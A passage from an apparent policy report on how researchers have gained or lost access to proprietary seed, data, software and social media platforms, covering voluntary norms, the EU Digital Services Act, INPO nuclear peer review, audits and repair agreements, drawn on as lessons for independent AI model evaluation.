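Scientists who signed agreements also lost some of their standing as independent experts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that produce their own insecticide, relies on panels of outside scientists. It disqualified many of the most experienced entomologists from these panels because their agreements with seed companies looked like ties to industry.

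In February 2009, 24 corn-insect specialists from 17 states complained to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" and asked the agency to make companies drop the ban. They withheld their names from the public record because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation in their work.

The newspapers picked up the story, and the industry responded quickly. In June the American Seed Trade Association invited the scientists to meet with the companies in Ames, Iowa. By September it had approved research principles saying that public-sector scientists should be free to compare yields, test how well the crops resist pests, and study their effects on the environment. The principles didn't cover breeding from the seed, reverse engineering the patented traits, or developing ways to detect them.

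The companies refused to remove the research ban printed on the bag. Instead, each would sign a multi-year agreement with a university, exempting everyone who worked there from the ban.

Sappington and colleagues, several of whom had signed the complaint, welcomed the plan but saw weaknesses in it. Competition law prevented the association from forcing its members to adopt the principles, and a single company that stayed out could spoil a comparison of the whole market. The wording was also loose. Two large companies said informally that it allowed scientists to breed colonies of resistant insects, which are useful for studying how pests overcome a crop, but two others said it didn't.

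In Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010), another critic, Doug Gurian-Sherman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, predicted that companies would give seed to scientists they liked and make things difficult for the rest. He pointed out that the agreement was voluntary and nobody could really enforce it.

Three years later Elson Shields, a Cornell entomologist who had signed the complaint, said in an interview for Grist's *Genetically modified seed research* that the arrangement was "working fine" for scientists at major agricultural schools with agreements. But each company still chose which universities to make agreements with. Shields didn't know how they chose, and speculated that a company might avoid a university because it disliked the work of somebody there. The association's president, Andrew LaVigne, said instead that small companies didn't have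 enough lawyers to draft an agreement with every university.

Monsanto had an agreement covering all American universities, and it had signed many such agreements before the complaint. Shields admitted that he could have been studying its seed all along but hadn't known it. Companies that announce access programmes may therefore need to make sure that researchers know about them.

Outside scientists still had no access to seed that hadn't reached the market, so they couldn't look for unwanted effects before farmers started planting it. Embedded AI evaluators hope to fill a similar gap by studying models before release.

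The evidence for the seed principles is mostly testimony like Shields's, and I would trust it more if somebody had counted refusals before and after 2009. But Shields had been one of the complainants and had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, so the principles probably did improve access to seed already on sale.

Sharing norms didn't end the legal confusion over patents. Biomedical scientists had avoided the problem by not reading the patents, but researchers and breeders still struggle to work out what seed patents allow, and some breeders drop a line of work for fear of being sued, according to guidance from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2024). The department tells its own scientists to talk to its lawyers before giving up a line of work.

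### Data that authors promised to share

Many journals ask authors to state whether others can have the data behind an article. Authors often reply that the data are available "on reasonable request". This is a signed public promise, so it should be a good test of whether concern for reputation is enough to make scientists share.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested whether researchers share their data when they have said they will. They collected the 3,556 articles published in January 2019 by BioMed Central, a publisher of open-access journals. In 1,792 of them, the authors had indicated that they would share their data. The team asked all of these authors for it, and 122 (6.8%) sent it. Authors who had promised to share were no more likely to do so than authors who had made no promise.

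Most of the authors never answered, even after a reminder. Some who answered had decent reasons for refusing, for example that their patients hadn't consented to sharing. It is harder to excuse the ten who asked for a confidentiality agreement, received a signed one and then stopped replying.

The test was a little harsh. The team sent its emails about two years after publication, and some of the addresses no longer worked. The team was also studying data sharing and had no plan to use the data for new research, and an author might have made more effort for a colleague with a specific question. But the people it contacted were mostly scientists with an ordinary professional interest in openness, and a company with trade secrets has more reason to ignore such an email.

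A larger review, *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), found more mixed results across 105 studies covering more than two million medical articles. Private requests for data succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time, depending on the study. Where authors had promised data on request, the range was 0% to 100%, so authors do keep this promise in some settings. For articles published between 2016 and 2021, authors claimed to have made their data public in 8% of cases and had done so in about 2%. Claims of public sharing became more common over the years, but actual sharing did not. Only eight of the 105 studies had a low risk of bias, so the exact figures are uncertain.

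Stricter journal rules have sometimes helped, depending on what they require. In 2018 an international committee of medical editors began requiring a data-sharing statement in reports of clinical trials. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 trials from before this policy with 65 from after it. None of the earlier reports had a statement, and 11 of the later ones did. Five of those 11 promised data on request, but none of the five teams replied to the investigators. The investigators obtained data for two trials from each group, so the policy had not increased the amount of data shared.

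Rules that require authors to share the material itself seem to work better. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* covers 453 articles in eight journals and found that authors were 2.3 times as likely to share their code when the journal required it as when the journal only encouraged it. Journals with strict rules may attract authors who would have shared anyway, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

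The journal *Ecology Letters* tightened its rule by asking authors for a link to their data or code when they first submitted an article. *From policy to practice* reports a significant rise in the share of submissions with a link, though most still arrived without one. An editor can return submissions that lack a link. Hamilton and colleagues found that compliance with mandatory rules ranged from 0% to 100% across journals. Some of that variation may depend on whether anyone checks.

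The timing of a data-sharing requirement probably matters as much as its strictness. Authors will do tedious work to get a paper published, but they have less reason to do it for a stranger who requests the data two years later.

### Databases that customers may test but not write about

In the software industry, researchers have often been able to use a product but not to publish how well it worked. In 1983 the computer scientist David DeWitt and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, reportedly complained to DeWitt's department at the University of Wisconsin, and the company began to forbid customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other companies copied the restriction, which people in the industry call a DeWitt clause.

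Customers could still run tests for their own use. Academics who wanted to publish often disguised the product's name. DeWitt himself co-wrote a well-known 2009 comparison in which a commercial database appears only as "DBMS-X". Readers of such a paper can learn which technical approach is faster, but can't use it to choose a product or check a company's advertising. How much research these clauses prevented is hard to measure, since tests that people decided not to run or publish leave no record.

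Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had a similar ban: customers could not publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. When the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall in 1999, the company cited the ban and demanded a retraction. New York State's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company over the ban.

In 2003 a judge ordered the company to stop using the wording because it was deceptive. The company had put the ban under the heading "rules and regulations", which could lead customers to think that the law forbade them to publish. The ruling was useful but narrow. It left open whether a company may ban publication in a clearly written licence, and DeWitt clauses remained in use.

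More recently, some companies have loosened their terms voluntarily. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses let customers publish benchmarks on two main conditions. Customers must give enough detail for others to repeat the test, and they must let the cloud company test the customers' products and publish the results. Databricks, which sells data-processing software, adopted a reciprocal term in November 2021, within days of announcing a record on an industry benchmark, when it had reason to expect that it would do well in tests.

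Reciprocal terms suit rivals, because each has a product that the other wants to test. A university has nothing comparable to offer, but it still benefits, because the terms also let customers with no product of their own publish. It would be sensible for AI companies to copy the condition about repeatable tests, because it protects them from sloppy work without giving them a say over the conclusions.

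### Where goodwill ran out

Owners in all these fields could usually refuse without giving a reason, and hardly anyone would notice. A scientist who ignores an email about a cell line doesn't have to defend the decision, and neither does a seed company that never gets round to dealing with a particular university. Researchers had to survey hundreds of people to show how often requests in biomedicine went unanswered. With databases, the ban on publishing also made its effects harder to see.

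Owners were also least cooperative when the research could harm their interests. Laboratories held back materials from competitors, and seed and software companies objected to comparisons with rival products. An author who shares a dataset gains little and risks having someone else find a mistake in it. Even the custom of tolerating researchers' use of patented inventions failed at Duke once the patent owner had a grievance.

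Complaining was risky for the researchers who lost out. The entomologists withheld their names because they would need seed again the next season. A young biologist who denounces a famous laboratory may need its help, or a job there, a few years later. Gossip got most of Ellickson's ranchers to follow local norms because neighbours depended on each other about equally, but these researchers depended on the owners much more than the reverse.

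Owners were more willing to share when they wanted something from someone else. Seed companies needed the EPA to trust the evidence about their crops, authors needed an editor to accept their articles, and software companies wanted to test their rivals' products. Without that kind of pressure, owners often didn't answer scientists' reasonable requests.

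## What happened when social media platforms withdrew researchers' access?

Social media companies let outsiders study their data for more than a decade before any law required it. From 2018 they withdrew much of that access, and the European Union later passed a law to restore some of it. This is the closest recorded case to AI, because here too researchers wanted to examine a proprietary system that ran on its owner's servers.

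### What researchers used to have

Most researchers used the platforms' APIs. A political scientist could write a short program to download public Twitter posts mentioning a candidate. One free tool for academics supplied about 10 million posts a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) says researchers wrote thousands of papers with Twitter's data. Facebook's API let them collect posts and comments from public pages.

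CrowdTangle was easier to use. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free for newsrooms and later for academics. It showed, almost in real time, how many likes, comments and shares public posts were getting, so a journalist could watch a rumour spread just before an election.

None of these tools showed how many people had seen a post. In April 2018 Facebook agreed to share some of that information through Social Science One, a partnership designed by professors Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Foundations paid for the research, academics chose the projects, and Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication. On paper, these terms were better than most that AI evaluators have now.

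But Facebook still had to prepare the data, and it took nearly two years, citing privacy law. In 2019 the foundations threatened to pull out. The main dataset arrived in February 2020 and covered about 38 million web links. Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could identify individual users.

In September 2021 researchers learned that this dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, because it included only people whose political leanings Facebook could infer from their activity. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found the gap by comparing the dataset with a separate Facebook report on popular posts. Facebook called the omission a technical error and apologised. By then some researchers had been using the faulty data for a year and a half. Evaluators who rely on records that an AI company prepares for them run the same risk, and they may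 have no second source to check them against.

Another project came closer to embedded evaluation. Around the 2020 US election, outside academics worked with Facebook's researchers to design experiments, including one that showed some consenting users their feeds in chronological order. The academics had final say over the content of the papers, but Facebook's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the work was trustworthy but a poor model for the future, because the academics had "independence by permission".

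### Five withdrawals and the reasons for them

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data on about 270,000 people who installed it and their friends. He broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Newspapers revealed this in March 2018, and within weeks Facebook restricted its APIs to protect users' privacy.

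The privacy problem was real, but the 2018 restrictions were poorly targeted. Facebook had already cut off apps' access to data about users' friends in 2015. The restrictions also made it much harder to study public pages, including those of politicians and newspapers, which had little to do with Kogan's quiz.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook without the company's help. For their Ad Observatory, thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from CrowdTangle. The company said they had collected data without permission, and cited its duties under a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission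 wrote to Facebook that its claim about the settlement was inaccurate, because the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company ended free access to its API in February 2023 and introduced paid tiers in March, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) recounts. Musk said scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free service. That was a reason to vet users, but Twitter already vetted academics before giving them its research tool. Access at a useful scale now cost more than $40,000 a month, according to Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access*.

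Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its CrowdTangle tool in August 2024. The tool had embarrassed the company. From 2020, a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of the Facebook links with the most interactions, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Executives reasonably objected that interactions were a bad measure of what most people saw, and the replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts. But researchers have to apply for access to the library, and Meta excluded commercial newsrooms, which had been among CrowdTangle's main users.

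In July 2023 X, as Twitter was now called, also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, and of breaking the terms of service by *scraping* (automatically collecting data from web pages). A federal judge in California dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed the ruling.

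The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains what was at stake for other researchers. The Institute had argued in the case that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover losses caused purely by criticism. Such a limit would help a researcher whose report drives away an AI company's customers, but it would help much less if the company closed the researcher's account or sued over the cost of the queries.

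### How much research stopped?

Before Twitter's new prices took effect, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research asked researchers which projects were at risk, and they named more than 250. The coalition expected at least 76 long-term efforts, such as public dashboards, to end. In a letter published by Common Dreams (2023), it wrote that even studying the 535 members of the US Congress would become unfeasible. The most expensive tier offered 80% fewer posts than researchers had been getting, at about 400 times the price.

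After those predictions, the coalition surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters in September 2023. The survey found that they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. The media scholar Axel Bruns, in notes from a conference talk on the survey, puts this at about 60% of all the projects. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that most respondents also feared a lawsuit from X.

These figures probably overstate the average damage, since people who had lost a project had more reason to answer, and the coalition was campaigning against the change. They also leave out studies that never began. Even so, the evidence is much better than it is for database benchmarks or genetically modified seed, because researchers could name the work they had been doing when access ended.

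Twitter's decision was very public, unlike an unanswered email about a cell line. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals signed a protest letter within days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. Twitter went ahead anyway. The signatories had no money to withhold from the company. In the earlier formula, the probability of being noticed was close to 1, but Musk placed very little value on good standing with researchers.

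### What Article 40 requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, access had until then depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which left outsiders with limited ways to study the platforms' effects. Article 40 of the Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to give researchers access.

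The research must help people understand or reduce *systemic risks* in the EU. These are large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content, or damage to elections, fundamental rights or children's health. The researchers can work anywhere in the world, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

Researchers request public and non-public data through separate routes. They apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read on the site. They can work at a nonprofit instead of a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and keep the data secure. The platform must give access "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible.

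The process for getting non-public data is longer. Such data could show, for example, how a platform ranks posts or tests new features on its users.

1. The researcher first checks whether public data would be enough. If not, they apply through an EU website to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the act.
2. The researcher shows that they meet seven conditions. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator, lists them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and have proper security. They must also ask only for data they need, study systemic risks in the EU and publish the results free of charge.
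3. A researcher can apply to their own country's coordinator, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland. It has 80 working days.
4. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets out the data and a deadline.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve.
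6. The coordinator has 15 days to decide on the platform's objection. The two sides can then try mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to challenge the request itself under Irish law, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

This is close to the default of access that AI researchers might want. Once an applicant qualifies, the platform can withhold the data only if it objects in time, for one of a few listed reasons, and offers an alternative. According to the act's preamble, a platform's commercial interests also should not lead to researchers being refused data they need.

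The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it doesn't comply. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the fine could reach €6 billion and the penalties almost €14 million a day. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can also settle by making binding commitments.

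### How the Commission has enforced it

On December 5, 2025, X became the first company fined under the act. The Commission found that X had stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data independently and that its own application process was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. About €40 million of the fine was for researcher access, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). The rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements. eucrim reports that X got 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its access system and could face further penalties for continued violations.

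Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. The part concerning researcher access is roughly what a hundred customers would pay in a year at $40,000 a month, which is more than a token sum but little threat to a company of X's size.

X, Musk and X's parent company each brought a case against the European Commission in the EU's General Court in February 2026. They argue, among other things, that the Commission read the rule on public data too broadly and invented duties about how a platform must provide access (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. American AI companies that lose a dispute with a European regulator could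 also look to their government for help.

The Commission has moved more slowly against Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, and that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. TikTok replied that the demands conflicted with EU privacy law and asked regulators how to comply with both. TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 were about advertising. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and appealing against the removal of posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, says the findings on Meta's researcher access remain unresolved.

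The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, partly because the company was about to close CrowdTangle with no adequate replacement before that June's European elections. More than two years later, the Commission is still investigating whether Meta provides a third-party tool for monitoring elections as they happen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

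Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data about the German election campaign. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when the election ended. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the act.

A slow or uncertain penalty deters much less than its size suggests. In the earlier example, an AI company would gain 100 by refusing an investigation, and permanently losing its good standing would cost it at most 90, so it refused. If it were also certain to be fined 20 three periods later, the fine would be worth 20 × 0.9³, or about 15, today, with d = 0.9. The total cost would rise to about 105, and the company would cooperate. If there were only an even chance of the fine, it would add about 7, and the company would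 refuse again.

### Fifty requests, no approvals

The route to non-public data opened on October 28, 2025, three years after the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules, summarised in *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025). By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but obtained no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter that the process was improving as applicants got more guidance. In mid-September the coordinators had still approved no requests, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

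*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's rejection. The team applied for TikTok data on the day the website opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot for this procedure. The Irish regulator replied on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later, that the application had failed five of the seven conditions. It found, among other things, that the team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

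Strict vetting has a reasonable purpose. Non-public data can reveal a lot about millions of people, and the Cambridge Analytica affair began with an academic who broke the rules. But if a team this well prepared fails most of the conditions, the regulator probably hasn't explained its requirements clearly enough.

The refusals so far have come from regulators, at the vetting stage. Nobody yet knows how platforms will use their two grounds for objecting, or how often objections based on trade secrets will succeed.

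### Before and after the law

| | Voluntary access at its best | Public data under Article 40 | Non-public data under Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Academics, journalists, often anyone with an account | Researchers studying EU systemic risks, including at nonprofits | Vetted members of research organisations, on the same subjects |
| Who decides | The company | The company, which the Commission can fine | The regulator where the platform is based |
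| What they get | Public posts; for a few projects, data the company prepared | Whatever the platform accepts as public | Specified internal data |
| How the company can end access | By announcing it | Not lawfully, while the researcher meets the conditions | Only by persuading the regulator or a court |
| Record | Thousands of papers, then withdrawal | Uneven access; one fine, under appeal | Almost 50 requests by May 2026; no approvals by mid-September |

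The law has made it riskier for a platform to do what Twitter did in 2023. It has also given researchers a claim to internal data that was never part of the free APIs. But it hasn't restored the convenience of the old tools, which let a researcher start collecting posts about an earthquake on the afternoon it happened. Bruns reports that even on the faster route to public data, platforms' application processes vary widely and some platforms are slow to answer. In *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) studied data access requests in 2024, a year full of elections, and concluded that the pace did not match the urgency of the risks.

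Eligibility is also narrow. A for-profit newspaper could use CrowdTangle but will struggle to qualify under Article 40. A study of how a platform affects voters in Brazil isn't eligible unless it also bears on risks in the EU. Comparing five platforms takes five applications, just as researchers comparing several companies' seed needed a separate agreement with each. Preparing an application also costs money, and *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* describes a circular problem for younger and poorer researchers, who need funding to seek access to data when funders want to see that a project has access before they fund it.

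Platforms can also dispute what counts as "data", because neither the act nor its detailed rules define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, which are of little use to researchers who want to read what people wrote. Platforms and researchers also disagree about which data are public.

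### How platform data differ from AI models

Platform data are mostly a record of what people did, so researchers who have a copy can keep analysing it after the company withdraws access. But an AI model produces new behaviour each time someone uses it, so evaluators need to keep running it, and the company can retire the version they are studying. A right to receive data would therefore give AI researchers only part of what they need, even if companies fully complied.

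The risks of sharing also differ. A leak of private messages would harm the people who wrote them, but removing names or adding noise can reduce that risk. Chatbot transcripts carry the same risk, while model weights carry another. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and adding noise to the weights would not solve this, because it would change the model that the evaluator is trying to test. AI companies therefore have a better reason than Twitter had to keep the most sensitive access on their own machines.

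AI researchers have one advantage over social media researchers, because even an ordinary customer can experiment on a model by changing a prompt and comparing the answers, while users of a social network can't rerun an election with a different ranking of posts. But researchers who lost Twitter's API could still ask volunteers to donate their data or, at some legal risk, scrape the site, and outsiders can't reconstruct an unreleased model in either of these ways.

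In August 2026 the Commission brought an AI product under Article 40 by designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It used that category because ChatGPT can search the web and the act has no category for AI systems. The extra duties begin four months after a designation, and European researchers should then be able to ask for records of, for example, how ChatGPT answered questions about an election. But the act was written for services that the public already uses, and it has no provision for visiting a company to study an unreleased model. That falls to other laws, such as the EU's AI Act.

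## Can private agreements be made binding without a new statute?

The EU passed a law to restore access that social media companies had withdrawn, but older laws already offer ways to penalize a company for breaking a promise. Courts enforce contracts, regulators punish deception, and an insurer or a government buyer can require outside inspection before signing an agreement. However, someone with bargaining power has to use these tools, and AI evaluators have very little of it.

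### Tools that already exist

If an AI company signs a three-year contract giving an evaluator the same access as its own risk staff, then cancels after a year, the evaluator can sue. But courts usually award money to cover a loss, and an evaluator that charged no fee hasn't lost much. Judges are also reluctant to order people to keep working together, so the evaluator probably wouldn't regain access.

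The two sides can agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not if it is a punishment. Within that limit, the company could leave a deposit with a neutral party and forfeit it if it broke the agreement. In the earlier example, a company gained 100 by refusing an investigation and lost at most 90 in good standing. If it also immediately lost a deposit of 20, its losses would rise to 110, so it would cooperate. A deposit of 20 would not stop a company that stood to gain 1,000 by refusing.

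Normally only the people who sign a contract can enforce it. American courts make an exception for outsiders whom the signatories meant to benefit, so an agreement could name a university or a second evaluator and give it the right to sue. This would help if the first evaluator ignored a breach by the AI company because it wanted to be invited back.

If a company won't admit inspectors, an insurer can charge it more or refuse to cover it, and a stock exchange can refuse to list the company's shares. A listing rule could apply to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but exchanges compete for listings, and in the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most changes to their rules.

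A government can make outside evaluation a condition of buying a company's software. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. But a new administration can leave the condition out of the next contract.

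Lastly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking a public promise that mattered to them. A first offence often brings only an order to stop, but violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. An AI company that advertised its models as independently evaluated while shutting evaluators out would risk FTC action. It would be harder to build a case on a chief executive's essay about what the whole industry should do, and companies can avoid the risk by promising less.

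### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). Yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

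After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for the oil industry. INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each nuclear plant every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more on the report. They looked at training and safety culture as well as equipment, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

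INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants that got a 1.

INPO has since changed its inspections, according to its chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). It now alternates full reviews, usually by 18 to 25 experts, with visits by a core team of four, and sends more people to weaker plants. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

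Insurance adds a financial incentive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its members, charges less for plants with good grades. It also requires plant owners to stay active in INPO or show how they will get equivalent oversight elsewhere. No owner had ever left INPO, and the commission expected the insurer to consider withdrawing cover from any that did. This threat is stronger because federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance.

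The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can close a plant. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules and the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the regulator hears about it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and their concerns led the regulator to shut the plant. An industry panel INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

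Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at the worst-run plant could have ruined them all. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), drawing on later work by Rees and Neil Gunningham, attributes this success to peer pressure, the utilities' shared dependence on fragile public trust, and a permanent threat of government action. INPO is therefore weak evidence that an industry can police itself without law.

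Safety improved. By 2010 emergency shutdowns were much rarer than in the 1980s, and workers' collective exposure to radiation was far lower. But the regulator also became stricter after 1979, so the improvement can't be attributed to INPO alone.

Private oversight can also leave the public knowing less. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it thinks staff would be less frank if outsiders could read them. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator held back a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The regulator had also cut one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar.

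AI companies would find parts of this model hard to copy. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could lend each other inspectors, while no AI company would want a rival's engineers studying its training runs. Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. One, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the government would oversee small commercial reactors.

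Voluntary supervision has also failed outright. From 2004 the SEC supervised large investment banks through a voluntary programme that left much of the risk assessment to the banks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Audits before Congress required them

Many American companies paid for outside audits before any federal law required them to. By the economist George Benston's count, independent accountants audited about 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and about 94% by 1934. The companies needed money from lenders and shareholders, who wanted somebody to check the accounts.

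The exchange put pressure on the rest by announcing in January 1933 that companies applying to list their shares after July 1 would need audited accounts. By then the Senate was investigating Wall Street, and the Securities Act followed in May. The 1926 figure is therefore much better evidence of what companies do without a threat of legislation.

Few companies on the New York exchange were still unaudited when the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 were passed. But an audited company could still tell investors very little, and in 1926 only a little over half of listed companies had disclosed their sales. The acts mainly changed what an audit meant. Investors could now sue an auditor who had certified misleading accounts for a new share issue, and the SEC, created in 1934, could set rules for auditors' independence and for what companies disclosed.

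Requiring audits by law didn't make them good. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its assets. Its auditors had never counted the inventory or contacted the supposed customers, because accepted practice didn't require either. The profession soon tightened its standards.

Investors could ask AI companies for safety audits as they once asked for financial ones, but they have less reason to. False financial statements cost shareholders money directly, while many of the people an unsafe model might harm own no shares in the company that made it.

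### Repair agreements and the laws behind them

Mechanics need to read the software in modern cars and tractors before they can fix a fault. Manufacturers gave their own dealers the best tools, and independent mechanics wanted the same access. Like AI evaluators, they were asking a company to open a system it controlled.

In November 2012, more than 85% of the Massachusetts voters who answered the question backed a law giving independent repair shops the same diagnostic information as dealers. Carmakers didn't want a different law in every state, so in January 2014 their two main associations agreed with two repair-industry groups to extend similar terms nationwide. The repair groups promised to stop supporting new state laws on the subject, and a panel would hear disputes. The agreement depended almost entirely on the Massachusetts law and carmakers' fear that other states would pass their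 own.

The deal mainly covered information that a mechanic could get by plugging a tool into the car. Soon cars were also sending data wirelessly to their manufacturers, and repair shops worried they would lose access again. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a second law, by about three to one, that required carmakers to open this wireless data to owners and the shops they chose. The carmakers sued within weeks. Subaru and Kia responded to the law by switching off wireless services in new cars registered in the state. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled against the carmakers, and they appealed.

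John Deere signed its agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, in January 2023, when several states were considering repair laws for farm machinery but none had passed one. Deere promised farmers and independent mechanics access to manuals, tools and diagnostic software on fair terms. In return, the federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support laws that went further. Either side could leave on 15 days' notice if any such law passed, and Colorado passed one that April.

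The FTC and two states sued Deere in January 2025. They accused it of giving only its dealers the full version of its repair software, which forced farmers to pay dealers for many repairs. Deere denied breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson had opposed filing the suit and became the FTC's chair five days later, but the agency continued it. In June 2025 the judge refused to decide the case in Deere's favour without a trial. The suit relies on competition law because the agreement set no penalty for a breach.

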